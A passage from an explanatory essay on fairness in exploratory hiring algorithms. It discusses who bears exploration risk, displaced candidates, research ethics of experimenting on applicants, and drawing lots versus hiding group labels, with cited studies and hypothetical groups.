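A further question is who within a population should bear the burden of exploration. If only the hospitals in poor districts tried untested doctors, their patients would take all the risk for the whole city. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) studies how to share this burden between groups, drawing on a principle called proportional fairness. Under this principle, a division is fair if no other division would give some groups percentage gains that add up to more than the other groups' percentage losses.

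Sharing results isn't enough by itself, and may make things worse. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, had networks of ten managers hire from ten groups, with each manager seeing either only their own results or everyone's. When one group was better, 2,000 human players earned 17 per cent more in total if they shared results. When the groups were identical, sharing gained them nothing and made hiring much less equal. In more than 78 per cent of the games with sharing, over half of the last round's hires went to a single group. Networks of GPT-4o agents that shared results gave about 80 per cent of their jobs to one group, while isolated agents gave each group between 5 and 15 per cent.

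In Gao and Bai's simulations, more exploratory rules and more optimistic starting beliefs reduced this concentration but did not eliminate it. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a later version of the study, found the same pattern among hiring professionals. A government that published every firm's hiring results without also encouraging exploration could therefore increase sorting.

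An employer that already knows the groups are equal has no need to wait for a subsidy.

### Candidates who lose a place

Every place that goes to a Reku is one that somebody else doesn't get. At the firm Li and colleagues studied, 57 per cent of the applicants recruiters interviewed were Asian. The exploring algorithm would have lowered that share to 43 per cent, a difference of about 320 interviews out of 2,275, while hardly changing the white share. Most of the extra interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants would therefore have been taken from Asian applicants, another ethnic minority.

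If the groups are identical and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, an Aima who loses a post this way has no better claim to it than the Reku who gets it. She may have expected to benefit from the success of earlier Aimas, but she didn't earn that advantage.

This reply is less convincing when applicants have CVs, because an exploring selector sometimes passes over the person who looks strongest. Raghavan and colleagues contrast their work with research on "meritocratic fairness", which requires that nobody lose out to a less qualified applicant. Exploring selectors will sometimes break this requirement, but so will greedy selectors that misread a group's applications. An exploring selector should make fewer errors as it learns, whereas a greedy one may repeat its errors indefinitely.

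A rejected Aima could also object that the bonus is itself discrimination. The same objection applies to the diversity bonus that Wu and colleagues gave to language models. Li and colleagues point out that American regulators look for unequal treatment of applicants as well as unequal results, and an algorithm that considers race when awarding a bonus treats applicants differently.

The best reply is that the upper-confidence-bound rule gives a larger bonus to whichever group the selector has less evidence about. If the consultant had tried thirty Wekis and four Aimas, the Aimas would get the larger bonus. A smaller bonus also implies nothing bad about a group. This answers a complaint about contempt or favouritism, but the Aima has still lost a post partly because of her group. That loss is easier to justify to her if the bonus is temporary and she can find work elsewhere.

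### People as experiments

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) ask in *Exploring or Exploiting* when automated systems may experiment on the people who depend on them. They apply three principles from research ethics: respecting people's autonomy, minimizing risk, and distributing it fairly.

The risks of exploration in hiring are fairly acceptable. A Reku whom the consultant hires has applied for the job and probably wants it, unlike a social-media user who doesn't know a company is experimenting on them. Failure could still damage her career, so she should get the same training and support as anyone else. Employers would distribute the risk unfairly if they tried Rekus only in temporary or dangerous posts.

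Exploration is harder to reconcile with applicants' autonomy, because they haven't agreed to take part in an experiment, and asking for consent may achieve little if they would lose the job by refusing. Michelle Meyer, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), argues that running an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing an untested policy on everyone. She uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to see the risk and unequal power in an experiment but overlook them in the policy. A consultant who hires only Aimas is also following an untested policy without the Rekus' consent.

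Meyer shows that exploring need not be worse than the alternative, but selectors should still be open about it. An employer can easily tell applicants that it reserves some places for people it has little evidence about. Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* that nearly 40 per cent of users valued transparency above anything else in social-media experiments, including their purpose and effects. Job applicants may well care even more, because they have more at stake.

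### Drawing lots and hiding the label

A selector could avoid bonuses altogether by drawing lots among candidates who are nearly equal. A draw is a fair way to settle equal claims, and it also produces evidence about every group that takes part. Candidates should count as nearly equal when the selector can't tell them apart on the evidence. If they needed similar estimates instead, the consultant would never include a Reku, because he rates untried groups far below the Aimas. After ten successes, the Aimas' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 100 per cent, and the untried Rekus' anywhere from about 2 to 98 per cent. Since the ranges overlap, the Rekus go into the draw. If they really are worse, their range will eventually fall below the Aimas' and the draws will stop.

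Hiding the group label is simpler. A consultant in Toma City who couldn't see it would have to choose at random. Hiding it would also have worked in Komiyama and Noda's simplified market, where a CV means the same thing for both groups. The minority's one unlucky hire would have been one result among eleven and would hardly have changed the firms' estimate. But Komiyama and Noda think it is unrealistic to assume that a CV means the same thing for both groups. They cite evidence that students rate teachers higher when they believe the teacher is a man. A university that hid the sex of applicants for a teaching job would carry the students' bias into its hiring decisions.

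Li and colleagues tested the exploring algorithm without information on race, ethnicity or gender. The Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24 to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' 9.4 per cent, and the estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 per cent. Without data identifying these applicants as members of the largest group, the algorithm rated their education and work histories as more unusual and gave them larger exploration bonuses.

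Li and colleagues also tried a quota that made the greedy algorithm choose each group in proportion to its applications. The estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10 per cent, no better than the recruiters'. This is surprising, since the exploring algorithm chose more Black and Hispanic applicants and did much better. They attribute the drop to applying the quota separately to every 100 applicants, however strong or weak each batch was.

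| Case | Drawing lots when the evidence can't separate candidates | Hiding the group label |
|---|---|---|
| Toma City's consultant | Works | Works |
| Komiyama and Noda's firms | Works if they allow for how little they know about the minority | Works only if CVs mean the same for both groups |
| Coate and Loury's firms | Doesn't help, because they know that fewer Rekus have trained | Can raise training among Rekus or lower it among Aimas |
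| The airline with two untried pilots | Works if it draws before the first hire | Works |

An employer that hides the label from its recruiters should still record it. Otherwise nobody can check whether Rekus are getting hired.
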